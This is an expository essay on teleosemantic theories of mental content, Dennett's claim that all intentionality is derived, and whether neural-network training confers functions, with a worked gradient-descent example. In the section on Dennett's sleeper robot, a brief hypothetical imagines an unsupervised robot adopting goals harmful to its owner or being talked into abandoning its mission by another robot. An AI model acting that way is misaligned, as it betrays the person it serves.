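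Neander's theory centres on detection. A visual system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and those states are about those things. Selection can only favour sensitivities that some ancestors had. Ancestral frogs' visual systems were sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but never to nutritional value. The frog's state therefore means "something small, dark and moving", and a frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet has made no mistake. Misrepresentation is still possible, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain involved in vision, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

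The frog's visual system also responds to light on the retina, so Neander has to explain why the state isn't about the light. She argues that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

Neander supports this content by pointing out that it fits the science of vision, in which the brain represents an object's visible features before anything deeper, such as whether the object is edible. Shea objects that this content is bad at explaining failure. A toad that moves somewhere full of small, dark, moving things that aren't flies will do badly, and we can explain this by saying it mistakes them for flies. But Neander could say that the toad sees them correctly and does badly because they aren't food, which seems just as good an explanation.

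For Papineau, the frog's state means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction. Like Millikan, he starts from what makes the frog's behaviour succeed. But catching an insect does a frog no good unless the frog also swallows it, digests it and lives to reproduce, so the state might equally mean "stomach filler", "source of nutrients" or "aid to reproduction". Papineau excludes these meanings using Neander's idea of a specific function. The heart helps circulate oxygen and keep the animal alive, but its specific function is pumping. If the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates, the heart hasn't malfunctioned. Likewise, the frog's prey-catching mechanism has performed its specific function once it has caught the insect, even if the frog can't swallow it.

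Papineau argued in 2003 that the frog's state has no single content, because it contributes to catching, swallowing and digesting alike. He changed his mind because one can divide feeding into catching and swallowing without mentioning the state, and has to mention it only when explaining how the parts of the catching mechanism work. This is a good reason to choose catching over digesting, but it doesn't obviously settle whether the mechanism should catch insects or food.

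Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, as a counterexample to theories like Millikan's and Papineau's. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger and a liking for being in that state. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Their only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On theories like Millikan's and Papineau's, content depends on what made the behaviour succeed, so the state means "no snorf this way". On Neander's theory, it means "red". Pietroski finds "red" obviously right, since a kimu that saw a red flag among a crowd of snorf would eagerly join them. Papineau replies that we are imagining kimu with general-purpose vision, which they could also use to find apples or avoid blood. If they had that, their state might well mean "red" on his theory too. If the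 state only takes them away from snorf, "no snorf this way" sounds less strange. Shea adds that intuitions about such simple states deserve little weight, and we should ask instead which content best explains what the creature does.

### Properties that always occurred together

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that a history of selection can't settle what the frog's state is about. Suppose, unrealistically, that every fly in the frog's surroundings was a small, dark, moving thing, and vice versa. Snapping at flies would then have done frogs exactly as much good as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Fodor concluded that we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way. But if the state's content depends on which description we choose, the state doesn't have that content in its own right.

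Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and two properties can always occur together even though only one causes a given effect. Frogs that caught flies survived because flies are nutritious, and the flies' size and colour did nothing to nourish them. Selection therefore favoured catching something nutritious, even if everything nutritious was also small and black. Neander's theory is also causal but gives a different answer, because the flies' visible features, not their nutritional value, caused ancestral visual systems to respond.

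Either reply answers Fodor's argument as he stated it. The remaining problem is that both are right about the causes. Being small and dark triggered the frog's state, and nutrition kept the frog alive, so both properties helped to explain why the mechanism spread. This problem would remain even if flies and small, dark things had often occurred apart. Neander illustrates it with a population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin spread. It took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health and helped them to reproduce. All of these effects explain why the new form spread, so selection favoured it for the whole chain of effects.

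Papineau's specific functions are one way to choose a link in the chain. Shea instead requires that the same condition help explain both why the behaviour persisted and how a correlation with the internal state enabled the animal to achieve it. This rules out light on the retina, because a correlation with light explains only indirectly how the frog catches flies. It also rules out "something that promotes fitness", which restates the frog's success without explaining it. But it doesn't choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious object". Shea accepts this and describes the content as "flyish".

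Shea expects simple systems to have rough contents, which become more exact as a system uses a state in more ways. Many animals, for example, can tell which of two collections has more members. A collection with more members often has a larger total surface area, so a state that tracks number will usually track area too. But suppose an animal has learned, with many different kinds of object, that choosing the more numerous collection brings a larger reward. Of the two, only number will explain its success in all these cases.

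Some philosophers see nothing wrong with leaving the frog's content unsettled. Bergman argued in 2021 that this indeterminacy resembles ordinary vagueness, that there are good reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs and desires, and that it explains why philosophers still disagree about frogs. Others think it is a much more serious problem. Artiga wrote in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2020) that indeterminacy had played a leading role in convincing people that the naturalistic project might be doomed. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers connected with Rutgers University said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author disagreed and thought Dretske, Millikan, Fodor and others had made important progress.

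### What a desire is for

Desires are directive, and Papineau proposes that a desire is for the result it has the function of producing. That result explains why selection favoured desires of that type, or why learning did, if the result was rewarding. The desire for water has the specific function of getting water into the body. If someone drinks but a stomach disorder prevents the water from doing any good, the desire has still achieved what it was for. This is why our desires aren't all desires to survive and reproduce, even if they evolved because they helped our ancestors do so.

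Papineau then explains beliefs by desires. Suppose a hungry person goes to the fridge because of a certain belief. Going there will satisfy the desire for food if there is food in the fridge, so that is what the belief is about. But many beliefs contribute to any action, including beliefs about where the fridge is, so Papineau has to assign truth conditions to whole sets of beliefs and then work out what each belief contributes. Even if all of them are true, the action may fail because of something the person has no beliefs about, such as the strength of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the account needs further changes, and that it is unclear what they should be.

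Some desires also seem unable to have the right function. Nobody's ancestors benefited from wanting to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, and a desire for sunny weather or to change the past can't bring about what is desired. Papineau could reply that we form such desires by recombining concepts that got their contents from simpler beliefs and desires, much as we form new sentences from old words. But the encyclopedia's article says that this reply needs working out in detail, and it calls sophisticated thought the weightiest problem for teleosemantics in general. No naturalistic theory, teleosemantic or otherwise, yet explains clearly how people can think about democracy or quarks.

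An animal can have directive states without having desires. Papineau doubts that frogs have desires, because separate channels of visual information seem to guide how a frog catches prey, avoids obstacles and escapes looming threats, with no central system in which beliefs serve desires. For such simple creatures, Shea distinguishes directive from descriptive states by how they contribute to the system's functions. A state is directive if it contributes by producing a condition, so that there would be no point in having the state if the condition already held. It is descriptive if it contributes because the condition holds, whether or not the state produced it.

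A single state can pass both tests. The brain's command to raise the right arm is directive because its function is to make the arm go up. It is also descriptive because muscles in the legs and pelvis respond to it as a reliable sign that the arm is about to rise. They tense to keep the body balanced before any feedback from the arm arrives. Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations. The honeybee's dance is another, since it both shows where the nectar is and sends other bees there.

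It follows that having a state with directive content is much easier than having an intention. Some theories may even make content of some kind too easy to have. Millikan's arguably implies that every living thing has representations, and Shea's seems to imply that many plants and bacteria do. Tyler Burge objects that we explain nothing about a bacterium by saying that it represents its surroundings. Some defenders, including Artiga, accept the implication and argue that such descriptions do explain something. Peter Schulte instead adds a condition suggested by Burge's own work, that a sensory system must have constancy mechanisms, such as those that let us see an object as the same size when it moves further away.

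### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, would move and talk just as Davidson did, so Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But nothing in Swampman has a history of selection or learning. Standard teleosemantic theories therefore imply that he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions, and that he expresses no thought, true or false, when he says that it is raining. Many people find these conclusions incredible.

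Millikan denies that the heart of a chance copy such as Swampman would have the function of pumping, and she likewise denies that its thoughts would have content. She thinks the contrary intuition is false, just as people in 1700 would have been wrong to think there could be water that wasn't H₂O. She also argues that humans are a historical kind, united by descent, so any generalisation about humans that held for Swampman would hold only by accident. Shea points out that Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a human would, because the laws of gravity don't depend on ancestry. Millikan therefore needs to explain why content should depend on ancestry when falling doesn't.

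Neander tries to explain why the intuition is so strong. In nature, intricate organisation is such good evidence of function that we habitually infer function from it. The habit misleads us about Swampman's eyes, and she thinks it misleads us about his thoughts too.

This is less persuasive for thoughts because of consciousness. Many philosophers believe that what someone experiences depends only on the present state of their body, so if Davidson had experiences, Swampman does too. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which appears to be a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the present state of the body. Neander and Papineau instead deny that a conscious state must be about anything. Anyone who agrees with Searle that intentionality depends on consciousness will find both answers hard to accept.

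Papineau now concedes more than Millikan does. He allows that a Swampman, if one existed, could represent things, and even that teleosemantics would then be false. But no Swampman exists, and Papineau offers the theory as an account of what representation is in the actual world. He thinks an imaginary Swampman is no more relevant to that account than an imaginary kind of water is to the chemistry of actual water.

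Papineau also asks what we would gain by leaving history out. He argues that everything that actually represents anything in its own right has a history of selection, and that in practice nobody could work out how such a complicated system operates without considering what its parts are for. One could insist that a watch needn't have been made to tell the time, but there would be little point, since people made every actual watch for that purpose. This is convincing as practical advice. But Schulte objects that if content could exist without selection, even if it never does, then content can't consist in selection. Papineau does seem to give up the claim that it does by conceding this possibility.

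Shea gives a reason why history should matter, at least for simple systems. He imagines two that arise by chance. One, Catcher, robustly catches moving objects, adjusting its reach as they change course. The other, Misser, just as robustly reaches a little to one side, so that the objects glance off the edge of its hand. If we went only by what each now tends to do, catching would be a success for Catcher and a failure for Misser. Now suppose a chance change inside Catcher makes it behave like Misser. Its present dispositions don't settle whether it is failing to catch or succeeding at something new. If it had learned to catch things because catching brought rewards, it would clearly be failing. Shea thinks the point of attributing representations to such systems is to explain their successes and failures, so without a history there is nothing for the representations to explain.

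The required history can be short. As soon as feedback from its surroundings began to change how Catcher reached, catching could become one of its functions, and its internal states could start to have content. A swamp human would begin with only apparent memories, but would soon have real memories of the swamp. This makes the conclusion less shocking, but there would still be a brief period with no content. Shea also limits the claim to simple representations that don't involve conscious belief, and allows that a swamp human might have contentful thoughts from the first moment. That avoids the most incredible result, but it doesn't explain the content of human thoughts, which was the subject of Davidson's example. For simple systems, though, Shea's answer implies that something with no ancestors at all could acquire content through learning.

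Indeterminacy is the more serious of the two objections. Swampman shows at most that a history of selection or learning isn't necessary for content. Someone who conceded this could still believe that such a history gives the states of frogs, bees and perhaps people their content. Indeterminacy calls that belief into question too, because Millikan, Neander and Papineau could agree on every fact about how frogs evolved and still disagree about what the frog's state is about. The history alone doesn't settle which of them is right. It still rules out almost everything else, and fewer candidates remain as a creature does more with its states. But for simple creatures, selection doesn't seem to fix a content as exact as that of an English sentence, which Dennett doesn't consider a problem.

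## Dennett's argument that all intentionality is derived

Millikan, Neander and Papineau each defend an answer to what the frog's state is about. Dennett thinks there is often no answer, for frogs or for people, because natural selection designed both and neither has original intentionality. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) traces this argument to a conversation with Fodor. Dennett had proposed discussing a simple error, in which a vending machine accepts a worthless metal slug as a coin. Fodor called the example irrelevant because he agreed with Searle that such artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett set out to show that anyone who says this about artefacts must say it about people too.

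The argument, which Dennett also made in "The Myth of Original Intentionality" (1990), runs roughly as follows:

1. What a simple artefact's states mean depends on the purposes of the people who choose and use it. Where those purposes leave a question open, nothing else settles it.
2. If this is true of simple artefacts because they are artefacts, it is true of all artefacts, however intelligent.
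3. Natural selection designed human beings to preserve their genes, so we are artefacts too.
4. Our intentionality is therefore derived, and what we mean may be as unsettled as what a coin machine's states mean.

Someone who is certain that people have original intentionality can reverse the argument and conclude that an artefact could have it too. Either way, original intentionality is possible for both people and machines or for neither.

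### The two-bitser

Dennett imagines an American drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. He calls it a two-bitser, after the slang for a quarter. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a physical state, Q, which we might translate as "US quarter here now". Certain slugs also put it into Q, and it sometimes rejects a real quarter. Physics alone doesn't make these cases errors, since slugs produce Q by the laws of nature just as quarters do. They are errors only because the people who built, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

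Now someone ships the machine to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock, so the machine accepts them. Its state now means "quarter-balboa here now", and a US quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is already correct. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but its state can acquire the new meaning as soon as somebody sees a use for it.

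Fodor and Searle could accept all this, but Dennett treats people in the same way. Suppose someone takes Jones to a planet that has no horses, only schmorses, which look just like horses but belong to a different species. When Jones sees a schmorse, Dennett's opponents think he either wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks there need be no fact about which he believes. Dennett also imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors show the tribe acetylene, its members call it glug. If nothing they have said or done distinguishes methane from similar gases, Dennett sees no fact about whether they are mistaken.

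The glug example is persuasive, but it only shows that content can be indeterminate, which does not make it derived. The tribe's word may lack an exact meaning even though nobody outside the tribe gave it any meaning. The example of Jones is less persuasive. On a historical theory such as Millikan's, horses helped to give Jones's horse thoughts their function, so he is mistaken when he arrives and takes a schmorse for a horse. If he spends years feeding and riding schmorses, his thoughts may come to be about schmorses instead. There may be no exact moment when they change, but the same is true of most gradual changes.

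The two-bitser has no such history, because accepting slugs never changed how it worked. Only people's purposes could make Q mean one thing rather than another. The move to Panama shows that a state's meaning can depend on things outside the machine, but it doesn't show that those things must always include an interpreter.

### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett's second example is a much more capable artefact. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four centuries, and the sleeper can't count on descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. The sleeper therefore builds a giant robot that can carry the capsule out of danger and look for energy, as an animal does. Other people may have the same idea, so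 the robot may have to compete with other robots for fuel and water, and work out when to cooperate with them.

The robot's ultimate goal is to keep its owner alive, but nobody is awake to supervise it, so it has to form its own subsidiary goals. Some of these may lead to projects that last a century, and some may be bad for the owner. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission for another cause. It can monitor its own states and report what it takes them to mean. Yet if no artefact can have original intentionality, the robot only behaves as if it were deciding, wondering and planning.

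Premise 2 doesn't describe Searle's position accurately, because he objected to programs and not to artefacts as such. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he rejected the view that a computer can't be conscious because it is made of transistors and not neurons. He wrote that consciousness depends on whether a system has the causal powers needed to produce it. Searle could therefore say that the robot might have original intentionality if its hardware produced consciousness, but not merely because it ran the right program.

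Dretske rejected the premise for a different reason. He told Dennett that we could in principle make an artefact "that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it from the moment of its creation. At first the robot's states would have only the functions its engineers assigned. Once the robot had learned from its surroundings for a while, some of its states could have functions that didn't depend on anyone's purposes.

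Dennett replies, following Fodor, that Dretske has to draw an arbitrary line. On Dretske's account, a state acquires its meaning during a learning period and can be mistaken only afterwards, but nothing marks the end of that period. Dennett adds that if learning could give states definite meanings during a single life, natural selection could do the same for inborn states over the life of a species. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest for a purpose, even though it has no idea why it does so.

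The first objection is serious for a theory that divides an animal's life into two periods, but less so for Shea's theory, on which a function can develop gradually as feedback accumulates. The second is a problem for Dretske only because he denied that any beliefs or concepts are inborn. Millikan and Papineau already think that natural selection can give inborn states content, so for them Dennett's comparison is a reason to attribute original content to both evolved and learned states rather than to neither.

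The robot's new aims also make it less clear that all its content comes from its owner. A commenter on the blog post *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009) quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that intentionality is derivative only if it comes from something else with the same content. (EMH is the extended mind hypothesis, that tools such as notebooks can be parts of a person's mind.) A map of South Bend meets this condition because its makers had thoughts about South Bend. But if the robot finds a spring in the year 2250 and plans to return there, its plan is about a spring that its owner never thought about.

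Haugeland's condition is too strict, though. A calculator can display a number that nobody has thought of, and the display still has derived content because people have a general scheme for reading its digits. The robot's owner may have left a similar scheme for some of its states, such as a list of codes for types of fuel, but there may be none for states the robot developed later.

### Survival machines

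Dennett extends the argument from the robot to people using the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't find food or run from predators, but they do better if they help to build bodies that can. Dennett says that preserving our genes was the original reason for our existence, just as preserving the sleeper was the original reason for the robot's. We can still have interests that conflict with preserving our genes, and can even ignore that purpose altogether. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived from its owner's, then ours is derived from our genes', and they, not we, are the "Unmeant Meaners".

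Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that the sleeper wanted to survive, whereas genes don't want anything. He calls the intentionality of genes a clear example of the as-if kind and asks how literal intentionality could depend on metaphorical intentionality. He answers that genes don't design anything but only benefit from the design process of natural selection, or "Mother Nature". This process has no foresight and represents nothing, but it can still favour a design for one reason and not another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood.

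Dennett thinks this justifies using mental language about natural selection, and he gives an example from biochemistry. When cells build proteins, certain enzymes remove amino acids that don't belong. These enzymes don't recognise errors as errors. But they exist only because the things their predecessors removed were errors, so Dennett says natural selection "recognized" this, without representing it. He admits that one could describe the process without such language, though the description would be cumbersome and would miss a pattern that helps us predict and explain.

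Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, was surprised that so many philosophers dismissed or ignored the suggestion that we are survival machines. He pointed out that nobody disputes that bodies are products of a process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes. Dennett is right about the biology, but it supports only the claim that selection designed us in a loose sense. We need a further argument to show that our thoughts get their meaning from something else that has meaning.

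In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle denies that evolution could play this part. He argues that Darwin's great contribution was to remove purpose from evolution, and that nothing about natural selection is teleological or normative. If natural selection has only as-if intentionality, then we can't derive real intentionality from it. This seems to be a sound objection to any literal reading of "Unmeant Meaners". It is less effective against Millikan and Papineau, who don't think that natural selection means anything and need it only to explain why traits are there.

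Horst (2011), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, distinguishes two readings of Dennett's argument. On the strong reading, genes have intrinsic intentionality, and everything else gets its intentionality from them. Horst thinks most readers will find this more than a little suspect. On the weak reading, Dennett is challenging Searle to explain why derivation should stop at our thoughts. If words can get their meaning from beliefs, perhaps beliefs get theirs from simpler states inside the brain, as many cognitive scientists suppose. The weak reading is more plausible, but it shows only that we can't assume derivation starts with conscious beliefs, not that all intentionality is derived.

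### Four conclusions

Kenneth Aizawa and Fred Adams, two philosophers who defend original content, complain that Dennett seems to argue for four different conclusions:

- People have no original intentionality.
- All the intentionality that people have is derived.
- Original and derived intentionality are not really different.
- Nothing at all has original intentionality.

They argue that Dennett fails to establish any of these conclusions for thoughts. It also makes little sense to say that humans have only derived intentionality if there is no distinction between the original and derived kinds. And if humans have only the derived kind, it doesn't follow that nothing has the original kind, because humans might have got theirs from something that does. Haugeland compared derivative intentionality to the image in a photocopy, which must ultimately come from something that isn't a photocopy.

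Dennett answers this last point by saying that if anything has original intentionality, in the sense of not deriving it from any other source, natural selection does. This stops the regress, but it contradicts the fourth conclusion unless the intentionality of natural selection isn't really intentionality. On the most charitable interpretation, Dennett borrows his opponents' distinction to discredit it. He argues that humans also have only derived intentionality by his opponents' standards for artefacts, so the distinction fails to separate humans from artefacts and we should give it up. The four conclusions would then be stages of a single argument, but it would still depend on the claim that humans meet the same standards as artefacts.

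Adams disputes this in a comment on the 2009 blog post. He says Dennett and others blur two kinds of derivation. Content is causally derived if a causal process produced it, and semantically derived if a symbol means what another mind intended it to mean. The content of the first mind on Earth must have been causally derived, but it was not semantically derived because no earlier mind existed to give it meaning. Adams adds that a thinking machine would need symbols that were meaningful to it, and not only to its programmers, because of its own interactions with its surroundings.

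The distinction needs a theory of how such symbols get their meaning, and Adams mentions Dretske's and Fodor's theories as possible accounts. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa have no naturalistic theory of content of their own, although their account of thinking depends on underived content. This is a fair complaint about their positive view, but it doesn't help Dennett, because we can see that the first mind's content didn't come from an earlier mind without knowing where it did come from.

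### Does the biology support the symmetry?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, grants for the sake of argument that natural selection may count as a designer even though it has no plan. The question is whether selection explains what our minds are for the way a programmer explains what a program is for. Nanay raises two problems.

One problem is that selection may not explain why organisms have their traits at all. Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates individuals. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait, and her brother, who lacks it, dies young. Her daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when it is cumulative, meaning that changes build up over many generations. Nanay doesn't settle the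 dispute but points out that Dennett needs Sober to be wrong. So do most teleosemantic theories, at least if they are to explain how intricate systems such as eyes and brains arose. Sober's argument seems weaker for such systems, because selection in one generation affects which animals the next useful mutation can occur in.

Nanay's other problem is about types. A particular corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed that corkscrew, or corkscrews of that type, to open them. But natural selection never acted on the heart now beating in someone's chest. It acted on ancestral hearts, so their history can give this heart a function only if it belongs to the same type. Nanay considers three ways to decide whether it does:

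- Function can't settle the matter without circularity, because function is what we are trying to explain.
- Shape and structure can't either, because a malformed heart is still a heart, and fish hearts differ a great deal from ours.
- Common descent groups too much together, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but isn't a foreleg.

Nanay thinks that counting only recent ancestors doesn't remove the circularity, because we can decide how recent they must be only by asking when the trait's function changed. He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours isn't.

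If this objection succeeded, it would defeat much more than Dennett's argument, because nobody could use past selection to explain the function of a present heart. Griffiths also seems to have an answer to it. He counts selection over the most recent period long enough for a useless trait to have shrunk, and we can apply that test without first knowing what the trait is for. An eagle's forelimbs have kept their size over that period because they were good for flying, whatever amphibians once used theirs for. So selection can probably explain our functions, but that doesn't make our intentionality derived.

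Nanay illustrates this last point with his shirt, which is white partly because he managed not to spill coffee on it in the morning, though nobody would call its whiteness derived. He says a computer's intentionality is derived only if the programmer's work is enough to explain it. A program whose author decided what every symbol would stand for meets that condition, but it is less clear that a trained network does. Nanay mentions artificial systems that acquired impressive abilities without built-in routines, and says a more promising way to defend the symmetry is to deny that such systems' intentionality is derived.

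### Origin and constitution

These replies all suggest that "derived" is ambiguous. A state is derived in origin if something else explains why it exists. It is derived in constitution if its content is constituted by how someone else interprets or uses it. A map is derived in both senses, because people made it and it shows South Bend only because people read it that way. A child's thoughts are derived in origin, partly from the child's parents, but the parents' wishes don't determine what those thoughts are about.

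Horst draws a similar distinction and explains it with Aristotle's example of the word "healthy". Food is healthy because it helps make people healthy, so calling food healthy is an indirect way of talking about people's health. Similarly, saying that a map is "about" South Bend may be an indirect way of talking about what its makers and readers think. If so, "about" means something different when applied to maps than when applied to thoughts, and the difference isn't only causal.

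Horst also defines a causal kind of derivation. X has a semantic property derivatively if something else, Y, has the same property and this helps cause X to have it. This is narrower than derivation in origin, because the source must itself have the property. The essay *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist* defines derived intentionality similarly, as intentionality that derives at least partly from other, independently existing intentionality. By these definitions, people don't get derived intentionality from natural selection unless natural selection literally has intentionality. Since genes and natural selection interpret nothing, our thoughts aren't derived from them in constitution either. They are derived only in origin, which is compatible with original intentionality as Searle, Millikan and Papineau understand it.

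Dennett could reply that no content exists apart from interpretation. On his view, we can't say what an organ or a state is for without adopting the intentional stance, which means interpreting something as if it had beliefs, desires and reasons. Evolution left no "User's Manual" listing the real functions of things. The panda's "thumb" began as a wrist bone, which evolution adapted for a new job. Dennett denies that it is really a thumb or really a wrist bone, and says only that treating it as a thumb won't cause us any trouble. When two interpretations are equally well supported, he thinks there is no further fact that makes one of them correct.

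Dennett counts Millikan as an ally in the argument about the two-bitser, but they disagree about whether natural functions depend on interpretation. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), says that Dennett treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, from which we explain a thing by what it was designed to do. On Dennett's view, there is therefore always some freedom in interpreting the purposes of nature and of the creatures it produced. If functions are facts about past selection, as Millikan holds, biologists discover them rather than create them by interpretation. The panda's bone has its present form partly because it helped pandas grip bamboo, whether or not anyone adopts a stance towards it. The history may still leave several descriptions of a function open, as it does for the frog, but then the function is indeterminate, and no interpreter's view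 makes one description correct.

Unlike us, a trained machine has makers who have purposes for it. This doesn't by itself make its content derived in constitution, because people also have purposes for animals. Dennett mentions the laying hen as an example of deliberate design. Farmers bred hens to lay eggs, but when a hen sees a grain of corn, what it sees doesn't depend on what the farmer thinks. One might object that hens could see long before anyone bred them, while a network's internal states have no history before training. A closer comparison is the pointer, a hunting dog bred to freeze at the scent of a bird. Breeders' choices helped to produce the brain states that make it freeze. But if every breeder forgot what pointers were for, those states would presumably still be about birds or their scent.

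The same test applies to machines. If everyone began to read a chatbot's sentences as a code for chess moves, the sentences would take on a different derived meaning, as the two-bitser's state did in Panama. Most of the patterns inside the network would be unaffected, because nobody was reading them. They may have no content, or content that depends indirectly on the engineers' purposes. If a pattern has a function only because engineers wanted the system to do something, its content still derives from their minds, even if they never knew the pattern existed. If training can give it a function as selection gave one to the pointer's brain, the engineers' purposes explain how the pattern came to exist but don't give it its content.

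## Whether training is a form of selection

Natural selection spreads traits that help animals leave offspring, and gradient descent strengthens connections that help a network lower its loss. In both cases, what something did earlier helps explain why it is there now, and a heart has its function because of this kind of history. But gradient descent doesn't rely on random mutations, it usually works on a single network, and it produces no offspring. Whether training can give a network functions of its own depends on how much these differences matter.

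### What selection and learning share

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning can create functions for the same reason that natural selection can. Butlin describes both processes with a scheme of five elements:

- an entity with features that the process preserves or modifies;
- an environment;
- inputs from the environment to the entity;
- outputs, which depend on the entity's features and have effects on the environment;
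- feedback from the environment, which determines which features persist.

In natural selection, the entity is a population, its features are the traits of its members, the input is the state of the world a new generation faces, and the feedback is how many offspring each animal has. In training, the entity is the network, its features are combinations of weights, the input is a training example, the output is a prediction or an answer, and the feedback is the loss or the reward. On Butlin's account, once feedback stabilises a feature, the feature's function is to produce the effect that stabilised it.

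Butlin's example is AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Suppose a pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas. Training will tend to preserve the weights through which this pattern leads to the answer "panda", because that answer lowers the loss when the picture shows a panda. Those weights then have the function of leading from the pattern to the answer. AlexNet has little environment to interact with, since its answers during training affect only the score. Butlin thinks this matters to whether a system has goals, but not to whether its parts have functions.

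Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), apply the same idea to language models. Weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive training, much as traits that improve fitness are more likely to survive in a population. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that a configuration's function depends on how it helps reduce that error. They want this to support the view that a model's activations, the temporary patterns of activity that arise while it processes a text, represent things in the world. But training adjusts the weights, while an activation lasts only as long as the computation, so the argument needs a further step to cover activations. Millikan's chameleon example may supply it. If certain weights have the function of producing activity that matches something in the text, each new pattern they produce could have a derived function,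 as the chameleon's new skin pattern does.

### A network with two weights

A very small network shows how a weight can grow because of what it does. It has two inputs, each always +1 or −1, and must predict an answer that is also +1 or −1. The signal input always equals the answer, and the noise input is the result of a coin toss. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

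$$\hat{y} = w_s x_s + w_n x_n$$

Let the loss be $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - \hat{y})^2$, where $y$ is the right answer. Gradient descent then changes each weight by the step size times the error times that weight's own input:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,x$$

Both weights start at 0.2, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5, far larger than engineers would normally choose.

| Example | Signal input | Noise input | Answer | Prediction | New signal weight | New noise weight |
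|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1.0 | 0 |

On the first example, the coin happens to agree with the answer. The prediction is 0.6 too low, so both weights rise by 0.3. On the second, the coin disagrees. The signal weight now contributes +0.5 to the prediction and the noise weight −0.5, so they cancel out and the error is 1. The signal weight rises by 0.5 and the noise weight falls by 0.5. From the third example on, the prediction always equals the signal input and is right, so neither weight changes again.

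The signal weight grew because its input tracked the answer. If the answer had followed the other input, the first update would have been the same, but the answer to the second example would have been −1, and the weights would have ended at 0 and 1.0. So we can explain the signal weight's size by what passing on its input did for the predictions, much as we explain hearts by what pumping did for animals. The weight can also malfunction. If a fault later changed it to −1, the network would get every answer wrong, but the weight's history would still give it the function of passing on the signal.

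### Directed changes

Mutations are random in that they don't tend to occur because they would be useful, whereas gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but don't think it matters for theories of content. In both cases, they say, "an underlying optimization process creates a clear sense of a goal", and so of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

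Tending towards a minimum doesn't seem to be enough to give something a function. A marble rolling down the side of a bowl ends up where its potential energy is lowest, but being at the bottom isn't its function.

A mathematical result supports their conclusion better. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a procedure that never calculates a gradient. It adds a small random number to every weight of a single network and keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by $\Delta U$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the procedure is, and otherwise restores the old weights. They proved that when the random changes are very small, the average path of the weights over many runs is the path of gradient descent with step size $\beta\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma$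 is the typical size of a change. So blind variation with selective retention can take a network along the same average path as directed change. Anyone who thinks the random procedure creates functions therefore needs a reason to deny that gradient descent does too.

There may be such a reason, because the result also applies to the marble. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from the physics of a particle moving in a force field, with the network's weights in place of the particle's position and the loss in place of its energy. If the mathematics alone were enough to give weights functions, particles would have functions too. Butlin's scheme helps distinguish the two cases, since a weight stays at its value because of the predictions it helps to produce, while a marble stays at the bottom because the forces on it balance there, and not because of any effect of its being there.

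A second worry is that historical theories base functions on actual effects, whereas directed change seems to be explained by predicted ones. The random procedure tries out each change before keeping it, while gradient descent works out which change would help and then makes it. The signal weight therefore first rose because of what a larger weight would have done, not because of what a larger weight had done. But a change also has to last. The noise weight's rise from 0.2 to 0.5 lasted for one example, after which it pushed a prediction the wrong way and training reversed it. The signal weight's rise survived because no later example caused training to reverse it. Retention, rather than the original adjustment, therefore ties a weight to its actual effects. A change made on the last example of training has no function yet, just as a new mutation has none.

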